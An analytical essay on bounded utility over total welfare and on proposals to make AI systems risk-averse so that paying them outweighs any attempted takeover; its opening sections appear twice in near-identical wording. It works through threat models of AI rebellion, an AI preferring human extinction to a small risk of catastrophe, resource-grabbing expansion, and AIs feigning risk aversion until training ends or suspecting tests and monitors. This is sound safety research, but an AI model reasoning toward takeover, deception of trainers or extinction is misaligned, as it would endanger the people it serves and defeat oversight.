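# Bounded Utility over Total Welfare and Uncertainty about the Rest of the Universe

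## Total welfare, utility and attitudes to risk

An agent has bounded utility over total welfare if it ranks its options by a score that rises with total welfare but never passes some limit. Total welfare is the sum of the wellbeing of all beings everywhere, past, present and future, with suffering counted as negative. Utilitarians judge outcomes by this sum, and they usually take twice the welfare to be worth twice the risk. An agent with bounded utility ranks outcomes as they do but disagrees about which gambles are worth taking. The open question is whether they would still disagree much once the agent accounts for its uncertainty about the rest of the universe.

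An agent must choose between one unit of welfare for sure, say one good life, and a 50% chance of three units, with nothing otherwise. The gamble yields 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units on average, so a risk-neutral agent, which ranks options by expected welfare alone, will gamble. An agent that ranks options by the expected square root of welfare will take the sure unit, which scores 1, because three units score about 1.73 and a 50% chance of them scores only 0.87. This agent still prefers three units to one, but the second and third units add less to its score than the first. An agent whose score curves less may still gamble. If the score is welfare to the power 0.9, three units score about 2.69, so the gamble scores about 1.34, which is more than the sure unit's 1.

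Either answer seems tolerable when one life or three are at stake, but the stakes are different for a powerful AI whose utility is linear in total welfare. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) discusses an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a civilization originating on Earth might one day support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. A 10^−30 chance of bringing that about is negligible for ordinary purposes, but its expected value is 10^22 lives, more than a trillion times the number of people now alive. A risk-neutral agent would therefore sacrifice everyone alive today for that chance. Risk neutrality is also a worry when the probability of success is high. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes making AI systems cautious about resources, gives the example of a risk-neutral AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. It would give up the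 attempt only in exchange for at least half the universe. The AI in that example wants paperclips, but the arithmetic is the same if it wants welfare.

### Expected utility and what it leaves open

The square root in the example is a utility function: a rule that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the option with the highest expected number. To get the expected utility of an option A, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

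EU(A) = p₁u(w₁) + p₂u(w₂) + … + pₙu(wₙ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the levels of total welfare that A might lead to, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. If u(w) = w, expected utility is expected welfare. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a total utilitarian can accept all of expected utility theory while letting u be any increasing function of total welfare.

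The usual reason for maximizing an expectation is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Its axioms require that an agent can compare any two options, that its preferences are not circular, and that a small enough change in the probabilities never overturns a strict preference. They also require that if the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is, and likewise for any other odds. An agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function.

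The word "some" matters here. The theorem starts from the agent's preferences about gambles and constructs the curve from them. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between one unit for sure and a 50% chance of three. Give zero units a utility of 0 and three units a utility of 1; then one unit must have a utility of 0.5. Had the agent needed a two-thirds chance of three units before it would gamble, one unit would have a utility of 0.67, and the curve would bend more. Both agents satisfy the axioms. (The choice of 0 and 1 is only a choice of scale: adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no decision.)

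Counting every life equally therefore does not settle how much risk to take with lives. Tarsney imagines someone who cares only about saving lives, always prefers saving more of them, and is indifferent about which ones. The axioms still allow this person to be as cautious or as reckless as they like. They may prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, or even a 1% chance of saving 1,001 lives to saving 1,000 for certain. Given that more lives are better, the axioms require only that utility rise with the number saved. This rules out little beyond stochastically dominated options, those for which some alternative offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some.

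Tarsney considers this permissiveness a drawback in ordinary cases, and contrasts it with a stricter view, "primitive expectationalism". On this view, each outcome has an amount of value that doesn't depend on how gambles are ranked, and the agent must maximize expected value. If value increases linearly with welfare, the agent must be risk-neutral about welfare, and so must gamble in the one-or-three choice.

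Many people will not find that answer obvious. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao describes a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving all of them and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The other is certain to save 400. Zhao grants that many of us would choose to save the 400 and that nothing seems obviously wrong with doing so, but ends up defending risk-neutrality. The traditional argument against the safe choice is that the risky policy would almost surely save more people over many independent repetitions. According to Tarsney, most philosophers think this argument fails because nobody faces an infinite series of such choices. Zhao's own argument is a repaired version of the traditional one.

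There is another argument for risk-neutrality that needs no repetition, and it seems to me harder to answer.

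## Total welfare, utility and attitudes to risk

An agent has bounded utility over total welfare if it ranks its options by a score that rises with the amount of welfare in the universe but never passes some limit. Total welfare is the sum of the wellbeing of all beings everywhere, past, present and future, with suffering counted as negative. Utilitarians judge outcomes by this sum, and they usually consider a 50% chance of twice the welfare exactly as good as the original amount for certain. An agent with bounded utility agrees with them about which outcomes are better but disagrees about which gambles are worth taking. It is an open question how much they still disagree once the agent accounts for how little it knows about the rest of the universe.

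Suppose an agent can have either one unit of welfare for sure, where a unit is one good life, or a 50% chance of three units and otherwise nothing. The gamble yields 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units on average, so a risk-neutral agent, which ranks options by expected welfare alone, will gamble. An agent that scores outcomes by the square root of their welfare will take the sure unit, because one unit scores 1, while three units score about 1.73, and half of that is 0.87. This agent still prefers three units to one, but the second and third units add less to its score than the first. With a gentler curve, such as welfare to the power 0.9, the agent would gamble, because three units score about 2.69 and half of that is more than 1.

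Either answer looks tolerable when one or three lives are at stake, but the stakes are much larger for a powerful AI whose utility is linear in total welfare. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, discusses an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a civilization originating on Earth might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. Even a 10^−30 chance of bringing that about has an expected value of 10^22 lives, more than a trillion times the number of people now alive. A risk-neutral agent would trade everyone alive today for that chance if it could. A similar problem arises at better odds. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems cautious about resources, describes a risk-neutral AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. No offer smaller than half the universe would persuade it to cooperate instead. The AI in that example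 wants paperclips, but the same arithmetic applies to one that wants welfare.

### Expected utility and what it leaves open

The square root in the example is a utility function: a rule that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the option with the highest expected number. To get the expected utility of an option A, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

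EU(A) = p₁u(w₁) + p₂u(w₂) + … + pₙu(wₙ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the levels of total welfare that A might lead to, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. If u(w) = w, expected utility is expected welfare. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a total utilitarian can accept all of expected utility theory while letting u be any increasing function of total welfare, linear or not.

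The usual reason for maximizing an expectation is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Its axioms require that an agent can compare any two options and that its preferences do not run in a circle. A small enough change in the probabilities must never overturn a strict preference. And if the agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds, whatever C is. An agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function.

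The theorem leaves the shape of that function to the agent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between one unit for sure and a 50% chance of three. Give zero units a utility of 0 and three units a utility of 1; then one unit must have a utility of 0.5. Had the agent needed a two-thirds chance of three units before it would gamble, one unit would have a utility of 0.67, and the curve would bend more. Either pattern satisfies the axioms. (The 0 and the 1 only fix a scale: adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no decision.)

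So counting every life equally does not settle how much risk to take with lives. Tarsney imagines someone who cares only about saving lives, always prefers saving more of them, and is indifferent about which ones. The axioms allow this person to prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. They also allow the person to prefer a 1% chance of saving 1,001 lives to saving 1,000 for certain. Utility must rise with the number of lives saved, which rules out stochastically dominated options (those for which some alternative has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value). Otherwise, the utility curve can bend as sharply as the person likes, in either direction.

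Tarsney counts this permissiveness as a drawback in ordinary cases, and contrasts it with a stricter view, "primitive expectationalism". On this view, each outcome has a value that is independent of any gambles, and the agent must maximize expected value. If value increases linearly with welfare, the agent must be risk-neutral about welfare and so must gamble in the one-or-three choice.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao describes a disease that has infected 1,000 people. We can either save 400 of them for certain or take a 50% chance of saving all 1,000 and otherwise save nobody. Zhao defends risk-neutrality, which favours the gamble, but grants that many of us would choose to save the 400 and that this does not seem obviously wrong. The traditional argument against playing safe is that the risky policy almost surely saves more people in the long run. According to Tarsney,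 most philosophers think this argument fails, partly because nobody faces an infinite series of choices. Zhao's case for risk-neutrality is a repaired version of it.

Another argument for the straight line doesn't rely on repeated gambles, and it is probably harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with n people. The agent can either give a benefit to one of them, picked at random, or take a 1/n chance of giving a slightly larger benefit to all of them. Each person has a 1/n chance of benefiting either way, and gains more if the agent gambles, so everyone, thinking only of themselves, should want the gamble. Yet with a million people the gamble almost certainly helps nobody, and an agent whose utility curve bends enough will turn it down, against the interests of every person involved. This is a real objection to caution about total welfare, just as accepting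 the trade at odds of 10^−30 is an objection to the straight line.

People are cautious with money because a tenth million dollars buys less happiness than the first. Saving a tenth life, however, does no less good than saving the first. An agent with a curved utility function over welfare can accept this and still prefer safer options, because the curve represents how it ranks gambles.

### Curves with and without a ceiling

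A concave utility function rises by less and less as welfare grows, and an agent with such a function is risk-averse about welfare. A concave function can still be unbounded. The logarithm, u(w) = ln w, rises by about 0.69 with every doubling of welfare, so it grows without limit. Suppose total welfare is 1, and the agent can either double it for sure or take a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger total, with no change otherwise. The logarithmic agent takes the gamble if the larger total exceeds 2^1000, or about 10^301. A large enough finite total exists for every probability above zero. The logarithm therefore still leads to fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a great enough good is always better than a certain modest good. The logarithm is also undefined at or below zero, which is a problem here because total welfare can be negative.

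A ceiling removes fanaticism about good outcomes. The standard example is the CARA function (for "constant absolute risk aversion"), which Forethought recommends as an ideal for AI systems, with wealth in the place that welfare has here:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Utility approaches 1 but never reaches it, and the positive number α sets how sharply the curve bends. Starting from zero welfare and with α = 0.1, the sure unit has a utility of 0.095 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.130, so the agent gambles. With α = 1, the figures are 0.632 and 0.475, so the agent takes the sure unit. The agent's preference switches at α ≈ 0.48. At α = 1, the agent would refuse the gamble however large the prize, because a 50% chance of any prize has an expected utility below 0.5.

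The CARA function is bounded above but not below, so an agent with this utility function is still fanatical about bad outcomes, though not about good ones. With α = 1, a total of −10 has a utility of about −22,000. An agent starting at zero would refuse a gamble with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of that total, even if every other outcome were arbitrarily good.

Solving both problems requires utility to have a floor as well as a ceiling. A simple example is u(w) = w/(1 + |w|), which runs from −1 to 1. Such a function cannot be concave everywhere, because an increasing concave function falls without limit as w decreases. To have a floor, the curve must flatten out on the negative side too, which gives it an S shape. The agent is then risk-seeking over negative outcomes. Suppose total welfare is zero and the agent must choose between a certain loss of one unit and a 50% chance of losing three.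 The expected utilities are −0.5 and −0.375, so the agent takes the chance, although the expected loss is larger.

An upper bound on utility has an odd consequence even when nothing bad can happen. With α = 1, five units of welfare already have a utility above 0.99. The CARA agent would therefore prefer five units with some probability p to any amount with probability 0.99p, if the alternative in both cases is zero. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories that permit such preferences "timid". They call theories "reckless" if they recommend giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of enormous gain. They show that a theory that is neither timid nor reckless must allow preferences that are not transitive, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Anyone who recommends bounded utility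 has in effect judged timidity to be the least bad of these three options.

### Measuring risk aversion

How cautious an agent is can depend on how much welfare there is already, so it helps to have a measure that applies at each level. Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, derives the standard one, which economists name after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. Toda's agent has wealth, but the mathematics carries over to welfare. Let total welfare be w, and let ε be a small gamble that is neutral on average. Ask what amount a the agent would give up for sure to be rid of the gamble. It is indifferent when

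E[u(w + ε)] = u(w − a)

where E stands for the expected value. For a small gamble, the left side is approximately u(w) + ½u″(w)Var(ε), where Var(ε) is the variance; the term in u′ drops out because ε averages zero. The right side is approximately u(w) − a·u′(w). Setting the two equal gives

a ≈ (−u″(w)/u′(w)) × Var(ε)/2

The factor −u″/u′ is the agent's absolute risk aversion at w. Dividing by u′ removes the effect of the arbitrary scale of utility on u″. Doubling every utility, for example, doubles u″ without changing any choice.

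For the logarithm, u′ = 1/w and u″ = −1/w², so absolute risk aversion is 1/w, which shrinks as welfare grows. For the CARA function, u′ = αe^(−αw) and u″ = −α²e^(−αw), so absolute risk aversion is constant at α. At w = 10, a logarithmic agent and a CARA agent with α = 0.1 would each give up about 0.05 units to avoid a coin flip that adds or removes one unit, which has a variance of 1. At w = 1,000, the CARA agent would still give up 0.05, but the logarithmic agent would give up only 0.0005. The S-shaped function also has a ceiling, but its absolute risk aversion is 2/(1 + w) when w is positive, which shrinks with growing welfare much as the logarithm's does.

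### Local payoff and background welfare

An agent's choice never affects all the welfare there is, though the calculations with one unit and three mostly started from zero, as if it did. Total welfare w is the sum of the local payoff, which is the welfare that the choice adds or removes (Tarsney's "simple payoff"), and the background welfare b, which is all the welfare in the universe that the choice does not affect. Utility depends on this total, so an agent choosing between one unit for sure and a 50% chance of three must compare u(b + 1) with ½u(b) + ½u(b + 3).

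For a logarithmic agent the sure unit wins if (b + 1)² is greater than b(b + 3), which holds only when b is less than 1. With any more background than that, the agent gambles. For a CARA agent, e^(−α(b+s)) equals e^(−αb) × e^(−αs), where s is the local payoff. The factor e^(−αb) multiplies every option alike and cannot change their order, so b makes no difference. The same comparison for the other functions gives these results:

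| Utility function | Levels of background welfare at which the agent gambles |
| --- | --- |
| Linear | All |
| Logarithm (positive totals only) | Above 1 |
| CARA, α = 0.1 | All |
| CARA, α = 1 | None |
| S-shaped, bounded on both sides | Above 2, or below about −0.9 |

The S-shaped agent plays safe only in a narrow band around zero, even though its utility is bounded above and below. The table assumes that the agent knows the value of b. A real agent has at best a probability distribution over b (its background uncertainty) and must average the utility of each option over that distribution.

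## How diminishing returns are meant to make an AI satiable

An AI that has some chance of seizing control of everything will weigh that chance against what it would gain by behaving well. Forethought wants to make behaving well the better option, at a price humans can afford. Developers would train the AI so that money, computing power and other resources have diminishing marginal utility for it, and they would pay it for its work. If the AI turned out to have the wrong goals, it could spend its pay on them, but it would lose the pay if it rebelled and failed. This argument does not depend on the rest of the universe, so background welfare can be set aside for now.

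### The price of cooperation

Forethought's running example is an AI with a CARA utility function over its own wealth in dollars, with α = 0.01. The AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it resources worth some enormous sum W, and failure would leave it with nothing. Humans offer it x dollars to cooperate, but it is only 51% confident that they will pay. The utility of W is practically 1, so rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5, and the AI cooperates if

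0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds when x is more than 100 × ln 51, which is just over $393. Forethought gives the figure as about $394. The AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of controlling everything. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, it values $394 now as much as a wage of about 10 cents a day.

A risk-neutral AI would accept no less than half the universe, even if it were certain to receive what it was promised. If it were only 51% confident of receiving it, it would want about 98%.

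More generally, let p be the probability that the AI assigns to payment and q the probability that it assigns to a successful rebellion. When W is very large, the AI cooperates if

x > (1/α) × ln(p / (p − q))

With α = 0.01 and a 50% chance that a rebellion succeeds (q), an AI that is 90% confident of being paid will cooperate for $81. At 50.1% confidence, it will still cooperate for only about $622. But if the AI thinks payment is no more likely than a successful rebellion, no amount is enough, because even an infinite payment has a utility of only 1.

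In this formula, the price is inversely proportional to α. With α = 0.000001, it rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks is much less than a day of superintelligent labour would be worth. An AI with this α would seem almost risk-neutral in everyday dealings. For example, it would be indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 50% chance of $2,001.

Making α too large can lead the AI to steal. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates when α = 0.01 but steals when α is above about 0.07, because $10 then gives it more than half of its maximum possible utility.

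Forethought grants that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise, but thinks a sophisticated AI would not reason its way out of this, because the preference is coherent. CARA agents satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so nobody can lead them through a series of trades that leaves them worse off for certain. Forethought makes a similar case about repeated gambles. The coherence argument seems right, but an AI that cared about people might still have moral reasons to reconsider. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which everyone affected would want the gamble taken.

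### Why the curve needs a ceiling

Diminishing returns alone would not produce prices like these. The table below gives the smallest offer that an AI would take over a 50% chance of everything if it were 51% confident of being paid. It assumes that "everything" is worth $10^50, an arbitrary figure.

| Utility function | Smallest sufficient offer |
| --- | --- |
| Linear, w | 98% of everything |
| Square root, √w | 96% of everything |
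| Logarithm, ln(1 + w) | 10% of everything |
| CARA, α = 0.000001 | About $3.94 million |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | About $394 |

Square-root and logarithmic utility have no ceiling, so a large enough prize outweighs any offer that humans could make. Even if the logarithmic AI were certain of its pay, it would want about $10^25, around 100 billion times what the world economy produces in a year. It would want more if W were larger, whereas for the CARA agents, W hardly matters once it is large.

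The AI's utility also has to level off at a small amount of resources. If 1/α equals the resources of a galaxy, its utility is still bounded, but at the same odds it would want about four galaxies.

A single unbounded preference can make an AI insatiable even if its other preferences have diminishing returns. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a satiable desire for oxygen and an insatiable desire to improve the world add up to an insatiable set of desires. An AI with many messy goals probably has at least one that never levels off.

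Suppose, for example, that the CARA function has a tiny extra linear term, so that the AI's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w) + 10^(−40) × w. A prize of $10^50 then has a utility of about 10^10, while $394 still has a utility of about 1. The AI would therefore prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of taking over to its wage. But the extra term adds at most 10^(−37) for sums up to $1,000, so it would be practically impossible to detect in tests with affordable prizes.

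### From the AI's wealth to everyone's welfare

In Forethought's proposal, w includes only the AI's own wealth, meaning its net worth plus the present value of its future payments. If w is total welfare instead, it no longer measures something that belongs to the AI, so humans can compensate the AI only by raising welfare somewhere or by giving it money to do so.

An AI that values welfare, unlike one that values paperclips, wants much the same thing as humans. If it thinks humans are at least as likely to build a good enough future as it is to succeed in a rebellion, it has almost nothing to gain by rebelling, even if nobody pays it not to.

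If the AI is less hopeful about humans, the price depends on what welfare costs. Suppose one unit of welfare, meaning one good life, costs $5,000. Then an α of 0.01 per dollar is 50 per life, and the $394 buys about 8% of a life. So the AI would choose a 51% chance of adding 8% of one good life over a 50% chance of a flourishing universe. That preference may be tolerable in an AI that makes paperclips, but it's terrible in one whose purpose is to do good.

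A gentler curve is more reasonable but makes the AI more expensive to satisfy. If α is one in a million per life, the AI wants about 3.9 million good lives, which cost about $20 billion. If α is one in ten billion, so that the curve bends at roughly the scale of the Earth's population, the cost is about $200 trillion. That's more than the world economy produces in a year, and it assumes that the last life costs no more than the first. It is therefore hard to make an AI that cares about large numbers of people and is also cheap to satisfy.

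The change from wealth to welfare also makes it harder to keep the AI useful. Hedge fund traders are cautious about their own money, but their employers can design bonuses that lead them to take risks with the fund's money. Forethought would do the same with AIs. This works because the AI's pay is separate from the employer's wealth. An AI with CARA utility over total welfare is cautious about welfare itself, which its employer might want it to take risks with, and any bonus would just be more welfare.

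Finally, an AI that loses all its wealth ends up with about zero, whereas total welfare can be hugely negative. CARA's lack of a lower bound therefore matters much more when the AI's utility depends on total welfare than when it depends on the AI's own wealth.

### Extinction as the safe option

Forethought itself warns against combining CARA with unconstrained welfare maximization. Its example is an AI that values only human welfare and can convert resources into welfare at a constant rate, so being risk-averse about resources makes it risk-averse about welfare too. Suppose humans instruct this AI to do something that will almost certainly raise welfare greatly but slightly increases the risk of a hellish future. The AI might refuse even if the risk is well worth taking. It might also try to drive humanity extinct to avoid a small chance of a fate worse than extinction.

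It's easy to see how the mathematics leads there. Let extinction have a utility of 0. If humanity survives, let the future be arbitrarily good except for a probability h that total welfare is −R. The expected utility of survival is then

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (1 − e^(αR)) = 1 − h × e^(αR)

The AI therefore prefers extinction whenever h is greater than e^(−αR). With α = 0.01, this threshold is about two in a billion if R is 2,000 and about 4 × 10^(−44) if R is 10,000. Making the good futures better cannot compensate, because their utility is already at the ceiling.

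Forethought concludes that developers should at least constrain any concern for welfare by respect for rules, laws and human instructions. It doubts that companies would build an unconstrained welfare maximizer, because such an AI might ignore its instructions and do charity work instead, whatever its attitude to risk. An AI that mainly wants to follow instructions would count an egregious act of disobedience as a catastrophe, which it could best avoid by obeying.

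Giving the utility function a lower bound would also deal with the extinction problem. With the S-shaped function w/(1 + |w|), the worst possible future has a utility of −1, so survival has an expected utility of about 1 − 2h, and the AI prefers it to extinction unless h is close to a half or above. But the AI's caution would again depend on how much welfare already exists.

### Preventing catastrophes and mitigating them

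Forethought argues that a CARA agent cares almost as much about making a catastrophe slightly less bad as about preventing it, which weakens the case for the AI to take over in order to prevent one. Its example is an AI that scores the world by the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. One dollar is enough to make a blue paperclip or prevent a red one. The options are the same as before, with α = 0.01 and an offer of $394, but there is now an independent 20% chance of a catastrophe in which 2,000 red paperclips appear. A successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe.

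If the AI rebels, the chance of the catastrophe is 10%. If it cooperates, the chance is 20%, made up of a 10.2% chance of a catastrophe in which the AI makes 394 blue paperclips and a 9.8% chance of one in which it makes none. The paperclips raise the score only from −2,000 to −1,606, but this divides the term e^(−0.01w), which makes the outcome so bad for the AI, by e^3.94, or about 51. That removes 98% of the harm as the AI measures it. The AI therefore cares mainly about the chance of a catastrophe without the paperclips, which is 9.8% if it cooperates and 10% if it rebels. So it cooperates, and the number of paperclips needed to secure its cooperation is still 100 × ln 51.

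The reply is correct given its assumptions, but they may not hold for an AI that values welfare. The payment has to be several times 1/α to make much difference. If α is one in a million per life, 394 extra lives reduce the harm by only 0.04%. The AI must also expect to receive and spend its pay in the worlds where the catastrophe happens. Forethought calculates that an AI that is 50% confident of this will follow instructions that double the risk of catastrophe, and one that is 90% confident will tolerate a tenfold increase. But when the initial risk is tiny, an instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would need to be more than 99.9% confident to follow it.

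These calculations also depend on the AI thinking it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a rebellion. If it thinks the reverse, its fear of catastrophe becomes another reason to rebel.

### Expansion without a gamble

A satiable agent will not risk a modest, likely gain for a chance of vastly more. It still wants more, though, because the CARA function never quite reaches its ceiling and any gain is slightly better than none. An AI with α = 0.01 that is certain of $800 has a utility of 0.9997. If failure would leave it with nothing, it will attempt a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is above 99.97%. But if a takeover requires no sacrifice and cannot fail, it will take over.

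Forethought would prefer an AI that did not care about resources at all, but it thinks such an AI would be very hard to train, because resources help with almost any goal and AIs need to acquire them in many training tasks. It also accepts that payments may not restrain an extremely powerful AI. It hopes they will work on earlier AIs, which would have reason to suspect that an apparent opportunity to take over was a test, or that monitors would catch them. Humans could pay these AIs to reveal any bad goals and to help align their successors.

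*If Anyone Builds It* is mainly concerned with powerful AIs, and argues that such an AI doesn't have to choose between the Earth's resources and those elsewhere, because it can take both. Humans have endangered chimpanzees mostly without wishing them harm, because people wanted land and wood as well as what they already had. This is a good argument against relying on the indifference of a satiated AI. It is weaker against an AI that values welfare, which would count the harm to humans as a loss, though it might still judge that other beings would make better use of the Earth.

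An AI could also expand to be surer of what it has, a problem Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI whose only goal is to make at least a million paperclips should, after making them, still give some probability to having miscounted. If it has no other use for the universe's resources, it may as well use them to reduce that probability. Bostrom also considered satisficing agents, which accept any plan that is good enough. This rule doesn't favour modest plans, so the first acceptable plan the agent finds may be to take over the world.

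Bounded utility can strengthen an AI's motive to protect the welfare it has already secured, relative to its other motives. Suppose an AI with α = 1 has secured 10 units of welfare but sees a 1% chance of losing them all. Eliminating that risk would raise its expected utility by about 0.01, while an eleventh unit, equally at risk, would raise it by less than 0.00003. Eliminating the risk is therefore worth about 350 times as much to this AI as another unit. A risk-neutral AI would prefer the extra unit, because it would gain 0.99 expected units from that and only 0.1 from eliminating the risk.

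An AI with a limited goal might still want vast resources to secure it. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to paint a certain car red, but could always spend more energy checking the colour and building defences around the car. An AI that wanted to protect something until the end of time might want the universe's resources to keep out aliens who could arrive millions of years from now. I expect such motives to matter little while expansion is dangerous, because an AI that could easily lose a fight is safer avoiding one. They matter most once the AI is strong enough to expand safely, which is also when payments stop working.

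### Training models to be risk-averse

This assumes that developers can give an AI the right curve. Without deliberate intervention, models seem to be becoming less risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and measured the guaranteed amount that each model considered equally good. The amount was 7.57 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1, and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they classify as risk-neutral. Anthropic's recent models are exceptions. Claude Opus 5 is more risk-averse than its competitors, and Opus 5.5 is even more cautious and often refuses to choose. All of these gambles had even odds, so the results don't show how the models would treat a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

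Developers can easily train models on small gambles, and Forethought thinks risk aversion is unusually easy to reward correctly because a formula gives the right answer. But nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so the AI would have to learn risk aversion from low-stakes gambles and retain it when the stakes are astronomical.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether this happens. They trained small models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and then raised the stakes by as much as 98 orders of magnitude. In each test question, a "Cooperate" option represents a cautious deal with humans, and a riskier option with a much larger prize represents rebellion. In one question with medium stakes, the model has $70,000 in the bank. It can take an 86% chance of gaining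 $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and in either case it loses the $70,000 if the gamble fails. A risk-neutral agent would take the second gamble. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar would take the first, because it chooses almost entirely by the chance of losing its savings, which is 14% in the first gamble and 22% in the second.

The main model was Qwen3-8B. Before training, it chose to cooperate in about 2% of the situations with astronomical stakes. The results after training depended on the method:

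| Training method | What it involves | Rate of cooperation at astronomical stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating worked answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | The same, with some questions in which the best options are exactly tied | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adding a vector to the model's internal activations as it runs | 39% |

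Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3, in Gemma-3-12B and in Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained a reward model, which grades answers. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs, but recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one.

So caution carries over to much higher stakes, which was far from guaranteed. But a 70% cooperation rate is much too low for a safeguard, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. An AI with a 70% chance of cooperating at each of ten independent opportunities to rebel would have only a 3% chance of cooperating every time. The models were also small, and the choices were hypothetical.

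Another approach is to train a model on a description of the kind of agent it should be. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person "constitutions" in which the model describes itself as risk-averse about resources and states the CARA formula. They then used a copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt to teach a copy without it. They tried this on two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. The Gemma models learned to behave almost exactly like their teachers, but the Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions.

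The order reversed when the format of the questions changed. The best-trained Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on worked answers or preference pairs. The Gemma models had no such advantage, and the largest was too cautious in every case close to the point of indifference. All four models also showed an unintended stronger preference for immediate reward.

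In the Gemma models, where the training worked best, caution about money carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to the number of lives saved. So we can't safely assume that an AI with the right attitude to its own wealth has the same attitude to other people's welfare.

An AI with ambitious goals might also pretend to be risk-averse until training is over. Forethought thinks this is less likely than with other training targets, because risk aversion is simple and a model might learn it before it can scheme. It also argues that developers have more room for error, since an AI with bad goals is still safe to deal with if it pursues them cautiously. These are reasonable grounds for trying to train risk-averse AIs, but they don't show that the caution would survive a real chance to take over.

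### Desires that are already cheap to satisfy

Developers might not have to change an AI's attitude to risk if its desires are easy to satisfy. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026), Alex Mallen gives the example of an AI that wants a high score for its work. Developers can easily give it one, and need not use the score to change the model they deploy. Mallen compares such desires to hunger, which isn't a moral motive but is compatible with being a good person, and becomes dangerous mainly when people have to steal to eat.

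To decide what to offer the AI, developers would have it choose between a guaranteed outcome S and a gamble. The gamble would give a 99% chance of the outcome the AI most wants among those that take few resources to provide, and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. The developers would adjust S until the AI was roughly indifferent. S would then have a utility of about 0.99, on a scale where the neutral outcome is 0 and the best low-resource outcome is 1. The developers would provide S for as long as they did not catch the AI undermining their control. If the AI wanted nothing that took many resources, it would rebel only if its chance of success were greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep their word. With 95% confidence, for example, it would need about a 94% chance of success.

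Mallen sees three ways this could fail. The AI may not believe the developers, may be very confident of winning, or may have other desires that are hard to satisfy. In the last case, the method could make matters worse. If 90% of an AI's motivation comes from easily satisfied desires and 10% from ambitious ones, then once the easy desires are satisfied, the ambitious ones would determine its behavior, although the AI would still risk losing what the developers give it. Mallen does not expect the method to restrain AIs that are vastly more powerful than humanity.

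An AI's preferences are also hard to identify. When Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. Some preferences are also inherently hard to satisfy. Mallen includes preferences about things that happen far away or in the future, where developers have little control. A preference for more total welfare is of this kind, because it covers welfare in distant places and in the future.

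## How background uncertainty straightens a curved utility function

An AI whose utility depends on total welfare doesn't know that total, because it is uncertain about the rest of the universe. This uncertainty can make the AI nearly risk-neutral about the outcomes it can affect, even if its utility function is sharply curved.

Suppose an AI is about as easy to satisfy as possible. Its utility is 0 when total welfare is zero or less, rises linearly to 1 as total welfare goes from zero to one unit, and stays at 1 above that. If the AI knows that background welfare is zero, one guaranteed unit gives it the maximum utility of 1, while a 50% chance of three units, or of three trillion, has an expected utility of only 0.5.

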